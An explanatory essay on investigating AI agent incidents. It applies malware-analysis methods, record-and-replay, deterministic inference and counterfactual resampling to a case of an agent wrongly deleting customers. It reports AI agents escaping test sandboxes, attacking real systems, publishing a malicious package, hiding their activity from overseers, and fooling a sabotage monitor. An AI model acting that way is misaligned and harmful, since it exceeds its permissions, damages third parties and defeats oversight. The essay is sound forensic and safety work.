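Early antivirus software relied on signatures, which are byte sequences taken from a known malicious file. A signature works only if every copy of the program contains those bytes. Polymorphic malware encrypts the same program with a different key in each copy, and also varies the short routine that decrypts it. An early example, the 1260 virus, appeared in 1990. Metamorphic malware rewrites the program itself, so copies that do the same thing contain different instructions even after decryption.

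Analysts got past encryption by letting the program decrypt itself. They ran the suspect file in an emulator, a software imitation of a computer, until the original program appeared in memory, and then checked that program against their signatures. The same approach works on "packed" files, which are compressed or encrypted. Analysts run the file in an isolated machine, let it unpack itself, and copy the unpacked program from memory.

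Software can often detect a packed file without running it, because packed data looks almost random. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organizations. The file had a valid-looking signature from a software publisher, but its randomness score was close to the maximum and few other programs in those organizations came from that publisher. Running the file in a sandbox confirmed that it was malicious.

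Unpacking does not help with metamorphic code, because there is no constant program to uncover. Analysts therefore compare what programs do, such as which files they open and which processes they start. In *Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host* (2009), Kolbitsch and colleagues represented this behaviour as a graph. Each node is a system call, and an arrow connects two calls if the second uses data from the first. In *Scalable, Behavior-Based Malware Clustering* (2009), Bayer and colleagues took under three hours to group more than 75,000 samples by their recorded behaviour.

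A more recent case is FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe was written partly with a language model. Unit 42 found seven versions on customers' machines, all compiled within six days in January 2025. Their hashes differed, but the versions used similar techniques, including disabling Windows' built-in antivirus and deleting backup copies of files.

An agent's scripts are closest to the metamorphic case, since there is nothing to decrypt but the code itself changes.

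### What Cohen's theorem rules out

In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984), Fred Cohen proved that no detector can correctly classify every possible program as a virus or not. The proof starts by assuming that such a detector, D, exists and always gives an answer. Somebody could then write a program, P, that runs D on P's own code and does the opposite of what D predicts:

- If D returns "virus", P stops without spreading, so P is not a virus.
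- If D returns "not a virus", P spreads, so P is a virus.

D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The argument also works with "deletes a genuine customer" in place of "spreads", so no tool can inspect every possible script and always predict correctly whether it will delete one.

Virus detection still works in practice because it doesn't have to be perfect. The theorem doesn't rule out antivirus software that raises some false alarms, misses some viruses, or stops after a few seconds without a verdict.

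The investigator's question is also easier than Cohen's. The 7,500 scripts have already run, each on one particular set of data, so the investigator can use a complete database audit log to find out whether any of them deleted a customer. Cohen's theorem would matter again if the company wanted proof that a saved script could never delete a genuine customer from any future database. Limiting what the agent's database account can delete would be a better safeguard, because it doesn't require predicting what a script will do.

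### Two scripts with the same behaviour

Suppose a script at the subsidiary deleted 37 customers one night. The investigator wants to know whether this was the same failure. After connecting to the database, the script from the original incident ran these lines:

```python
ids = open("stale.txt").read().split()
for i in ids:
    db.execute("DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = ?", [i])
db.commit()
```

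The subsidiary's script ran these:

```python
with open("to_remove.csv") as f:
    batch = [(line.strip(),) for line in f]
cur.executemany("delete from customers where id=?", batch)
conn.commit()
```

The scripts have no line in common, and their hashes are unrelated. To compare their behaviour, the investigator normalizes the operations in the kernel and database logs by removing file and session names, replacing each customer number with "id", and combining repeated statements into one. Both scripts then reduce to the same three operations: read a list of customers, delete those customers, and commit the change.

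The investigator then draws an arrow wherever data or an effect passes from one operation to another. For example, an arrow connects the list to the deletion because the customer numbers match. The result resembles a provenance graph without the details that tie it to a particular night.

For comparison, an ordinary merge reads a list of duplicate customer records, moves each duplicate's orders to the record that will remain, deletes the duplicate and commits both changes.

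| Run | Arrows in the behaviour graph | Similarity to the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Original incident | list → delete; delete → commit | – |
| Subsidiary | list → delete; delete → commit | 2/2 = 1 |
| Ordinary merge | list → move orders; list → delete; move orders → commit; delete → commit | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The similarity score is the number of arrows that appear in both graphs divided by the number that appear in either. The subsidiary's script matches the incident exactly, even though its code is different.

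However, the ordinary merge's graph contains the whole incident graph, so a search for any run that read a list, deleted those customers and committed the change would return every night on which the agent merged anything. The search also has to require that no orders moved. Even then it would raise some false alarms, since a duplicate customer with no orders has nothing to move.

The incident graph can also miss runs that did the same harm in a different way. A script might delete every customer with no order since January, without using a list, or copy the customers to be kept into a new table and drop the old one. The investigator should therefore search first for the harm itself, meaning customer records that existed before a run, were missing afterwards, and had not been merged into a remaining record. The investigator can then use behaviour graphs to group the results, much as the investigators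 of the Hugging Face intrusion clustered about 17,600 actions.

Searching for the harm requires the earlier state of the database. If the company deletes saved customer records after 90 days, it can search only the most recent 90 nights this way. For the other 210 nights, it would have to rely on older backups, the audit log and the saved scripts.

### Malware that queries a language model

Some recent malware is more like an agent because it requests code from a language model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes several examples.

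The malware PROMPTFLUX used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own source code. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. But each rewrite had to keep the Gemini access key, the decoy program and the instructions for the next rewrite, so analysts had constant elements to search for. PROMPTFLUX also saved Gemini's replies in a log file with a fixed name. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the malware was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

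APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program sent fixed prompts to a Qwen model through Hugging Face and ran the commands that came back. The commands could vary, but the prompts always named the same folder for the collected data. An investigator could search for the prompts in the program or for the folder on an infected machine.

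SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, tested how well such searches work. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe a year-long search of VirusTotal, a large collection of files submitted for malware checks. They first looked for text in the format of model providers' access keys and found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless programs whose developers had accidentally exposed a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

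The team also searched for prompts inside programs and had a language model judge whether each one suggested malicious intent. This led them to MalTerminal, which used GPT-4 to write ransomware or code for controlling a machine remotely. It may be the earliest known malware of this kind. The program contained a web address that OpenAI had since retired, and the team used this to estimate the program's age. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used MalTerminal in an attack.

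Searching for keys can miss a program that uses a model that needs no key from a provider. PromptLock, a research prototype from New York University, used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to write new scripts from fixed prompts. The security company ESET (2025) announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, and NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* later explained its origin. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the paper on the prototype, concludes that defenders can no longer rely only on traditional signatures. It recommends monitoring access to sensitive files and controlling outgoing calls to language models.

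Prompts can also be poor evidence. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 describes HONESTCUE, malware that requested code from Gemini and ran it in memory, leaving no copy on disk. It requested ordinary-looking programs, so someone reading the prompts without the surrounding malware would probably not consider them malicious. Analysts still connected many samples because they differed only slightly and all came from one VirusTotal account.

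The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware whose operators can replace its access keys and servers while it runs. A search for an old key would miss the malware after such a change, but investigators could still search for its main prompt, which is fixed.

| Program | What the model produced | What stayed constant |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the program | Access key, decoy program, name of the log file |
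| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands for collecting data | Prompts, model name, output folder |
| PromptLock | Scripts for finding, copying and encrypting files | Prompts, model name |
| HONESTCUE | Code for downloading more malware | Prompts, much of the surrounding program |
| PROMPTSPY | Taps and swipes on the victim's screen | Main prompt |

The May report also describes LONGSTREAM, another malicious program, which shows why normalization matters. It contains a lot of irrelevant code, probably written by a language model, including 32 checks of whether daylight saving time is in effect. A comparison that counted every operation would give these checks far too much weight. An agent's scripts can contain similar but innocent clutter, such as progress messages and repeated row counts, and the investigator should remove any operation that did not affect the outcome.

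Unit 42 gives the strongest evidence that behavioural detection still works. It collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found 12 of them on customers' machines. The company's existing tools raised alerts for all 12. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware executes.

That conclusion is plausible for the 12 samples, but most of them were ordinary programs that people had written with AI's help or disguised as AI products. The search also used the hashes of the 405 known files, so it would have missed malware that rewrote itself on each machine, because its hash would have changed every time. The data from customers' machines ended in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. Google has since published several more reports, including one in November 2026 with the subtitle *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses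 a Significant Threshold*.

### Where the comparison with malware breaks down

People who disguise malware normally want every copy to do the same job, so a mutation engine (the part that changes the code) preserves what the program does. The code an agent writes may do something different on each run, as the customer deletion shows. Behavioural matching can therefore find other runs that did the same harm but miss a run in which the same misunderstanding had a different effect, such as closing accounts instead of deleting them.

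This also changes which constants are useful. PROMPTSTEAL's prompts distinguish it from other software, so they are good search terms. The customer agent's standing instructions are the same in every run, so searching for them would return all 300 nights. The investigator needs a feature that was present in the harmful run and absent from most of the others, and the "stale" line may be one.

On the other hand, the company has evidence that a malware analyst usually lacks. An analyst may have only a file, with no record of what the model returned on the victim's machine or what its operator wanted. The company has the prompts, knows the model version and has logs of each run. It can therefore search for possible causes as well as effects:

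- runs whose context included the document with the "stale" line
- runs that read a memory based on that document
- runs in which compaction dropped an instruction such as "merge, never delete"
- runs that used the same model version.

A run with the document but no wrongful deletion is worth keeping because it helps the investigator judge how often the line leads to harm. If a wrongful deletion happens in a run without the document, that would suggest that something else can cause the failure.

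Investigators could also search the comments in the scripts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found comments in a malicious program called CANFAIL that identified blocks of code as unused, and a language model had apparently written them. The customer agent might similarly have written "remove stale accounts" above a deletion. But comments can be wrong, and an agent can try to hide what it did, so a search should not depend on the agent's own description of its work. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one agent edited its GitHub activity to try to hide what it had done.

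### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

When Anthropic searched its records in July 2026, it had the advantages of owning them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from tests that should have had no access to it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day, after finding transcripts that suggested such access. By the next day, it had identified three incidents involving six runs.

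The incidents had little in common technically:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so that it was available.
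- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application.

A signature based on the code from any one of these incidents would probably have missed the other two. Anthropic found all three by searching for a condition they shared, which was internet access from a supposedly sealed test. It also did not have to assume that its models would behave like OpenAI's, which had exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out. Claude had used a connection that somebody left open by mistake.

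When Anthropic published its report on 30 July, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the activity, so waiting for complaints would not have worked.

Checking a sample might not have worked either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random 10 percent sample would have missed all six about 53 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 6), and a 1 percent sample about 94 percent.

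The full search was also incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had an AI agent search the transcripts, and the agent missed the set containing the fourth incident. The later search of 481 million transcripts first selected the 9.2 million, or about 1.9 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. SentinelLABS's search for prompts also used a language model to judge the results of a simpler search.

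The wider search found all four known incidents again. This is a useful check on the search, but weaker evidence that no other incidents exist, because Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search. The first stage could also miss a run whose transcript contained no sign of internet access, for instance because a script connected through a saved function and printed only "done".

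The second stage depends on the reviewing model's judgement, which the agent's reasoning can distort. Anthropic tested this with a separate monitoring system, designed mainly to detect sabotage. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the agent's chain of thought kept describing the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

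But removing the reasoning is not always better. The same monitor would have flagged the research model's run, but probably only because that model recognized the harm and described it. A reviewer should therefore examine each run both with and without the agent's reasoning, and a person should look at any run that either review flags.

The company in the customer example can test its search before relying on an empty result. The search should return both the night with 4,112 deletions and the subsidiary's night with 37. Using a copy of the database, the company should also run a few scripts that delete customers by other methods, such as a date rule or a replacement table, and check that the search finds those too.

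## Replaying a run and sampling the model again

The investigator can replay that night's run using a copy of the database from just before the deletion. The timeline has a gap between 02:09:40 and 02:13:10, when one of three scripts apparently wrote the list of customers that a later script deleted. Replay can show which script. The investigator has to call the model again to find out how likely it was to write the deletion.

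### Running the saved scripts again

The investigator would take these steps:

1. Restore the database, the agent's working files and its long-term memory to their state just before the run.
2. Rebuild the container with the recorded interpreter and package versions.
3. Cut the container off from live systems, because a script that can reach the real database may delete customers again.
4. Run the 25 scripts in order with their recorded arguments and environment variables.
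5. After each script, compare its printed output, exit status, files and database changes with the run record.

Listing the working directory after each script runs would fill the gap. If the second of the three scripts writes the list, and the list contains the same 4,112 customer numbers that disappeared, the investigator can change that script's link to the list from "possible" to "probable", or to "confirmed" if somebody saved a hash of the original list and it matches.

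A fuller replay also runs the version of the harness from that night. The harness assembles each context as before but receives the recorded reply instead of calling the model. This can expose faults in the harness, such as an instruction dropped during compaction or a script reformatted before it ran. If the harness uses a model to write its summaries, the replay has to supply the recorded summaries too.

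### Time, randomness and network replies

Replay works because a processor that runs the same instructions on the same data nearly always gets the same result. Differences between runs come from outside the program or from the timing of events. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugging tool that records everything that crosses the boundary between a program and the operating system's kernel. It records the results of system calls and the exact points at which the system interrupted the program.

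During replay, rr gives the program the recorded results of file and network operations instead of performing them again. An engineer could therefore step through the script that caused the incident line by line without endangering any database. To see what the database did, the engineer would still need to run the script against a restored copy.

rr helps only if it was already recording on the night of the incident. It made programs that do little work in parallel less than twice as slow, but it runs one thread at a time, so highly parallel programs slow down much more. O'Callahan and colleagues also assume that the program is not malicious, partly because rr makes an opening in the program's sandbox that hostile code could use to escape. That assumption may not hold for an agent that has tried to break out of its container.

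An alternative is to record a whole virtual machine from the layer beneath its operating system, so the recorder keeps working even if an intruder replaces that operating system. The recorder needs a copy of the virtual disk as it was at the start, all outside input, and the exact instruction at which each interrupt arrived. It does not need to log what the machine reads from its own disk, because the replay recreates that data.

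Most companies will have neither kind of recording and will have to rely on the run record. These inputs are easy to miss:

| Input | How it could change the customer run | What to record or restore |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | A script looks for customers with no order in the last 180 days | Start time of each script |
| Random numbers | A script checks a random sample of possible duplicates | Seed or the numbers drawn |
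| Order of items | A script keeps the "first" record in each group of duplicates | Python's hash seed and the order of database rows |
| Network replies | An outside service reports that two addresses match | Full text of each reply |
| Timing | Another program updates a customer during the run | Order of changes in the database log |

The order of items causes trouble because Python, by default, can go through a set of text values in a different order each time a program starts, and a database can return rows in a different order if the query doesn't specify one.

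*Proof of Execution* (2026) divides a run's dependencies into those a replay can recompute, those it can restore from a saved copy, and those nobody captured, which it cannot reproduce. A successful replay shows that the record is consistent with itself, but the outside world may have changed since the original run.

### Finding the first divergence

When a replay differs from the record, the investigator should start with the first difference, because later ones may be caused by it. Suppose the investigator replays the run three weeks after the incident, and the second script in the gap lists 4,390 customers instead of 4,112. The script counts back 180 days from the current date, so 278 more customers now qualify. Setting the container's clock to the original time brings the list back to 4,112. Someone who compared only the final databases would find 278 extra deletions and have to search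 all 25 scripts for the reason.

Comparing only the end of each run can also miss a difference. *Replayable Financial Agents* points out that two runs can give the same final answer after different executions, and can use the same tools but reach different decisions.

Replay tools for agents differ in how strictly they check a replay against the recorded run. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up each recorded model reply by a hash of the whole request, including the instructions and tool definitions. If the code reads the clock, strict mode fails and identifies the event responsible, while permissive mode lets the code pass. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, which checks both the position and the content of each request and stops at the first mismatch.

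Chronicle, the recording tool from Chawla and Koul, checks less. It returns each function's recorded replies in order, and raises an error if a function runs more or fewer times than before. It doesn't detect when two functions run in a different order if each runs the same number of times as before. It also runs any call that nobody marked for recording, so a replay could still contact a live system. It does not support parallel tool calls. Recording adds little delay, with a median of 23 microseconds per call.

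Some differences between the replay and the original run will remain unexplained. The restored environment may lack something the original had, or the saved script may not be the one that ran. The investigator cannot tell which from the replay alone and would have to go back to the script hashes and the kernel log.

### Testing a fix against the recorded run

Chronicle can also run new code at chosen points while taking everything else from the record. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay. Suppose the company adds a check that refuses to delete more than 50 customers without approval. The engineers can supply the model's recorded reply containing the script that caused the deletion, run the new check in a sandbox, and see whether it stops the deletion. They can repeat this test whenever they change the harness.

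Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures, including an oversized refund and a deleted production file. All six tests failed on the original code and passed on the corrected code. A conventional test that replaced every call with its recorded result could not distinguish the two versions, because it never ran the corrected code.

They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests detected 51 of these changes. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. No test based on those recordings could have detected 110 of them, because each recording covered only one input. The customer example has the same problem. A check with a limit of 50 deletions would pass the test based on the 4,112 deletions but would not have stopped the subsidiary's script from deleting 37 customers.

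Cut-point replay also runs out of recorded material once the new check refuses the deletion, because the model never received a refusal on the original night. The model might ask for approval or split the deletion into batches of 50, but the engineers have to call it to find out.

### Temperature and seeds

Calling the model again brings back the randomness of sampling. At each step, the model computes a score called a logit for every possible next token. The serving software converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

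pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose only three tokens are possible at the decisive point in the customer script:

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 2.40 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| UPDATE | 2.08 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| SELECT | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

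A lower temperature gives the most likely token more probability, and a higher one spreads probability more evenly across tokens. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit instead.

At other temperatures, the software needs a random number. In one common method, it draws a number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.55 would give DELETE, one from 0.55 to 0.95 would give UPDATE, and anything higher would give SELECT. The numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.

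A seed therefore fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. If the model computes a probability of 0.5501 for DELETE once and 0.5499 the next time, a random number of 0.5500 selects DELETE the first time and UPDATE the second. A difference this small rarely changes any single token, but a run can contain tens of thousands of tokens.

### Why the probabilities change

The probabilities can differ because computers round. Consider a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

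(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, each 4 is too small to change the rounded total. In the second, the two 4s add up to 8 first, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A language model performs billions of additions for each token.

The order of addition depends partly on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a GPU adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one request. If the batch contains only that request, the GPU splits the work between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four requests, each unit can take whole requests, and the same sum becomes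 ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ slightly, even though the request is identical.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows that a language model server can answer the same request differently because the other requests in its batch change. The cause is usually not parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, though people often blame them. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same answer every time, and a server that received exactly the same batch of requests would also give the same answers. The server seems random to a user because that user can't control what other users send.

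Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Eight in 1,000 is more than twice the failure rate in the customer example. An agent running at temperature zero could therefore still write a destructive script one night in 300 if the model's top two choices for some token were almost equally likely.

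The fix made the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

### Deterministic modes in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, both now have a mode based on this approach. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta version. The mode runs on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and vLLM's developers have checked it on several dozen models. It also covers temperatures above zero if the request includes a seed.

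The main drawback of deterministic inference is that it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent. Zhao and colleagues measured drops of up to 74 percent in the number of tokens a server could produce. They instead pad each batch with dummy requests to keep its size constant during text generation, which produced 15 to 324 percent more tokens than the usual fix. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism could cut a whole batch's output by 56 percent. It suggests that the slowdown may be why operators have mostly used deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

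The modes also don't work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the modes gave exactly the same logits under different conditions. One test changed the batch. Another compared processing text in bulk, as a server does when it reads a prompt, with processing the same text one token at a time, as it does when it generates an answer. The server may use different arithmetic for each. The table shows how many comparisons matched exactly, for two ways of computing attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another).

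| Deterministic mode | Llama 3.1 8B: batch | Llama: bulk or one at a time | Gemma 3 4B: batch | Gemma: bulk or one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, Triton | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 242 of 296 | 192 of 384 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 | 256 of 296 | 3 of 384 |

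The bulk-reading test matters to an investigator who wants to restart the model halfway through a script. The model originally generated the first half one token at a time, but the server would now read it in bulk, so the logits could differ slightly even with the right model, hardware and seed.

A mismatch in the last digits of a logit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these results do not mean that the text would differ as often. Qin and colleagues also built their own server and proved mathematically that its outputs do not depend on such conditions, assuming the model, hardware and software settings stay the same. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but the server was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

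Commercial services offer less repeatability. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, it promised only "(mostly) consistent" outputs in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, which it has since archived. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, says that the seed is a best effort, not a guarantee, and that longer outputs are less repeatable. Microsoft's responses include a "system fingerprint" that indicates when the provider's configuration has changed. A user on OpenAI's forum reports, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

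Some services have removed the temperature setting too. *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*, a post on a software company's support forum, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error if a request changes the temperature from its default. Investigators can still match the original run's temperature, since that run must also have used the default.

### When exact repetition is unavailable or unnecessary

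Even a perfect deterministic mode would not help if the model is no longer available. Vendors retire old versions, and they replace the models behind some names. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company replaced the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026 and will keep updating it. An investigator who uses that name in December to study a run from July would be testing a different model.

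Other conditions are hidden from the customer. A provider doesn't normally disclose which hardware handled a request or what else was in the batch. It may return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the investigator can't put the full reasoning back into the context. Running a downloadable model on the company's own machines avoids some of these problems, but the hardware still has to match. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested a small reasoning model that always chose the most likely token. Changing the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the batch size altered its accuracy by up to 9 percent and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

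An investigator rarely needs to reproduce the model's output exactly, because the company already has the script. An exact repetition could help to check which model wrote the script, or to compare two contexts without random noise, but it would not show how often the model writes such a script.

To estimate that, the investigator needs varied output, which a deterministic mode can prevent. According to SGLang's documentation, its deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another. An investigator who sent the same context 1,000 times without setting a seed could receive the same harmless script every time, which would count as only one observation. To avoid this, each request needs its own seed.

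### How many reruns are enough

Suppose the true chance of failure is 1 in 300 per run and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one failure in n reruns is:

1 − (299/300)ⁿ

With 300 reruns, this is only about 63 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure once, the investigator needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(299/300) ≈ 897

Each rerun makes about 40 model calls, so 897 reruns require nearly 36,000 calls. Each rerun also needs a fresh copy of the database.

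The same formula shows what a series of harmless reruns can establish. If 1,000 reruns produce no failure, the investigator can look for the failure rate p at which such a result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If 1,000 reruns produce no failures, the investigator can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, or roughly 1 in 334. That is just enough to cast doubt on a rate of 1 in 300, which would produce no failures in 1,000 reruns about 3.5 percent of the time. When no rerun fails, dividing three by the number of reruns gives a good approximation of the 95 percent upper limit.

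But the 1 in 300 figure is uncertain because it comes from a single failure in 300 nights. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54. About 160 reruns would probably be enough if the rate is 1 in 54, but the investigator would need about 36,000 reruns, or over 1.4 million model calls, if it is 1 in 12,000.

These calculations also assume that every rerun has the same chance of failure. If the provider changes the model partway through, or the harness returns cached replies, the reruns will provide less evidence than their number suggests.

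### Restarting just before the fatal script

The investigator can get far more information from each call by restarting from the saved context of the call that wrote the harmful script than by rerunning the whole task. In most complete reruns, the agent never reaches a similar situation. It might look for duplicates in a different way, or never write a list of "stale" customers.

Suppose the agent reaches such a context on one night in 60, and then writes a destructive script one time in five. Together, these give the original rate:

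1/60 × 1/5 = 1/300

Starting from the saved context, the investigator needs only 14 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing another destructive script, compared with nearly 36,000 calls when starting from the beginning. With 100 calls, the investigator can estimate the rate reasonably well:

| Destructive scripts in 100 | Plausible rate | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 3% | Differences in the test conditions, or an unlikely draw |
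| 20 | 13–29% | Both the context and the choices in this reply |
| 95 | 89–98% | Earlier steps, since the context had almost settled the outcome |

The investigator should run each new script on a separate copy of the database and count those that delete genuine customers, even if their code differs. Some replies may contain only a query to inspect the data first. The agent might still delete the customers two calls later, so the investigator has to let those runs continue in the sandbox before counting them as harmless.

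Moving the restart point can narrow the search. Suppose the deletion happens in 2 percent of runs restarted just before the agent writes the list, and in 20 percent of runs restarted just after. Then writing the list made the deletion much more likely. To learn which words in the context led the agent to write the list, the investigator has to change the context.

Luan and colleagues compared the two kinds of restart on 536 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together on web tasks. Complete reruns reproduced the same failure 68 percent of the time. When SymTrace replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and then called the model again, the figure rose to 81 percent. The advantage grew with the number of recorded steps:

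| Recorded steps reused | Increase in reproduction rate |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | 10 percentage points |
| 4–8 | 18 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 26 percentage points |

The trend supports restarting late in a long run like the one in the customer example, but the experiment used only one model, at temperature zero, and relied on a language model to judge whether two failures were the same. It also studied common failures, and a late restart could help more with a rare one, as in the calculation above, because complete reruns would almost never reach the right context.

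Conditions after the restart still vary. In one original run, Wikipedia answered a request normally, but during the replay it rejected the same request for exceeding a usage limit. An investigator can avoid this by returning the recorded reply whenever the agent repeats a request exactly. If the agent makes a new request, a simulation or restored copy of the service has to answer it.

The deletion rate after a late restart differs from the risk on an ordinary night. In the example, a 20 percent chance of deletion from the saved context corresponds to a nightly risk of only 0.3 percent. The company needs the first figure to understand the incident and the second to decide whether it can safely resume the nightly job.

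### What a failed reproduction leaves open

Suppose the investigator samples the model 1,000 more times at the call that produced the harmful script, and none of the new scripts deletes a genuine customer. The database log still shows the deletion, and the replay still shows which script did it. Even an accurate record of the run can contain a very unlikely output, so the failure to reproduce the deletion doesn't suggest that anyone falsified the record.

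Seeing no deletions in 1,000 calls also doesn't rule out the "stale" line as a contributing cause. The line might raise the chance of deletion from 1 in a million to 1 in 2,000, and 1,000 calls would still produce no deletion about 61 percent of the time. The model or its hidden settings may also have changed since the incident, in which case the 1,000 calls tested a different setup from the one that ran that night. An investigator can check by regenerating some of that night's ordinary calls. If the new replies consistently differ from the recorded ones, the test conditions have probably changed.

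A harmless rerun is also poor evidence of a fix. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. They also reran the 536 failed runs up to three times, again without changes, and about 7 percent succeeded. One of these successes was on a task that asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents still could not find the weather records, but this time they guessed 30 percent from general patterns, and the automatic checker accepted the answer.

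The investigator should therefore report the conditions along with the result. In the customer example, they could write that 1,000 calls from the saved context, using the recorded model version and a different seed each time, produced no destructive script, which puts the rate under those conditions below about 0.3 percent. If the recorded version was no longer available, they should name the version used instead and make no claim about the original model's rate.

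## Tracing an action to the prompt and context

Resampling from the recorded context shows how often the model would delete genuine customers, but not which part of the context leads it to do so. To find that part, the investigator changes one part of the context, samples again and compares the two rates. This method, called counterfactual resampling, lets the investigator test the claim that the "stale" line caused the deletion, meaning that the deletion would have been less likely without it.

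If A is the action, C is the context and s is a passage in it, the claim is:

P(A | C) > P(A | C without s)

The claim is about probability because the model might delete customers even without the line, or not delete them with it. It is also different from the claim that the line justifies the action. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "contributive" attribution, which looks for text that caused an output, from "corroborative" attribution, which looks for text that supports it. If the model deleted customers because it misread a harmless sentence, only contributive attribution would find that sentence, since nothing in the context supports the deletion.

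The investigator also has to decide exactly what to explain. "Why did the agent delete customers instead of merging them?" might lead to the "stale" line, while "Why did it delete these 4,112?" might lead to a script that counted back 180 days. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) criticizes methods that look for a single "primary" cause and proposes starting each trace from a written question instead.

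The experiment has five steps:

1. Find the decisive step in the run.
2. List the passages that could have influenced it.
3. Remove or rewrite each passage.
4. Resample many times with each version of the context.
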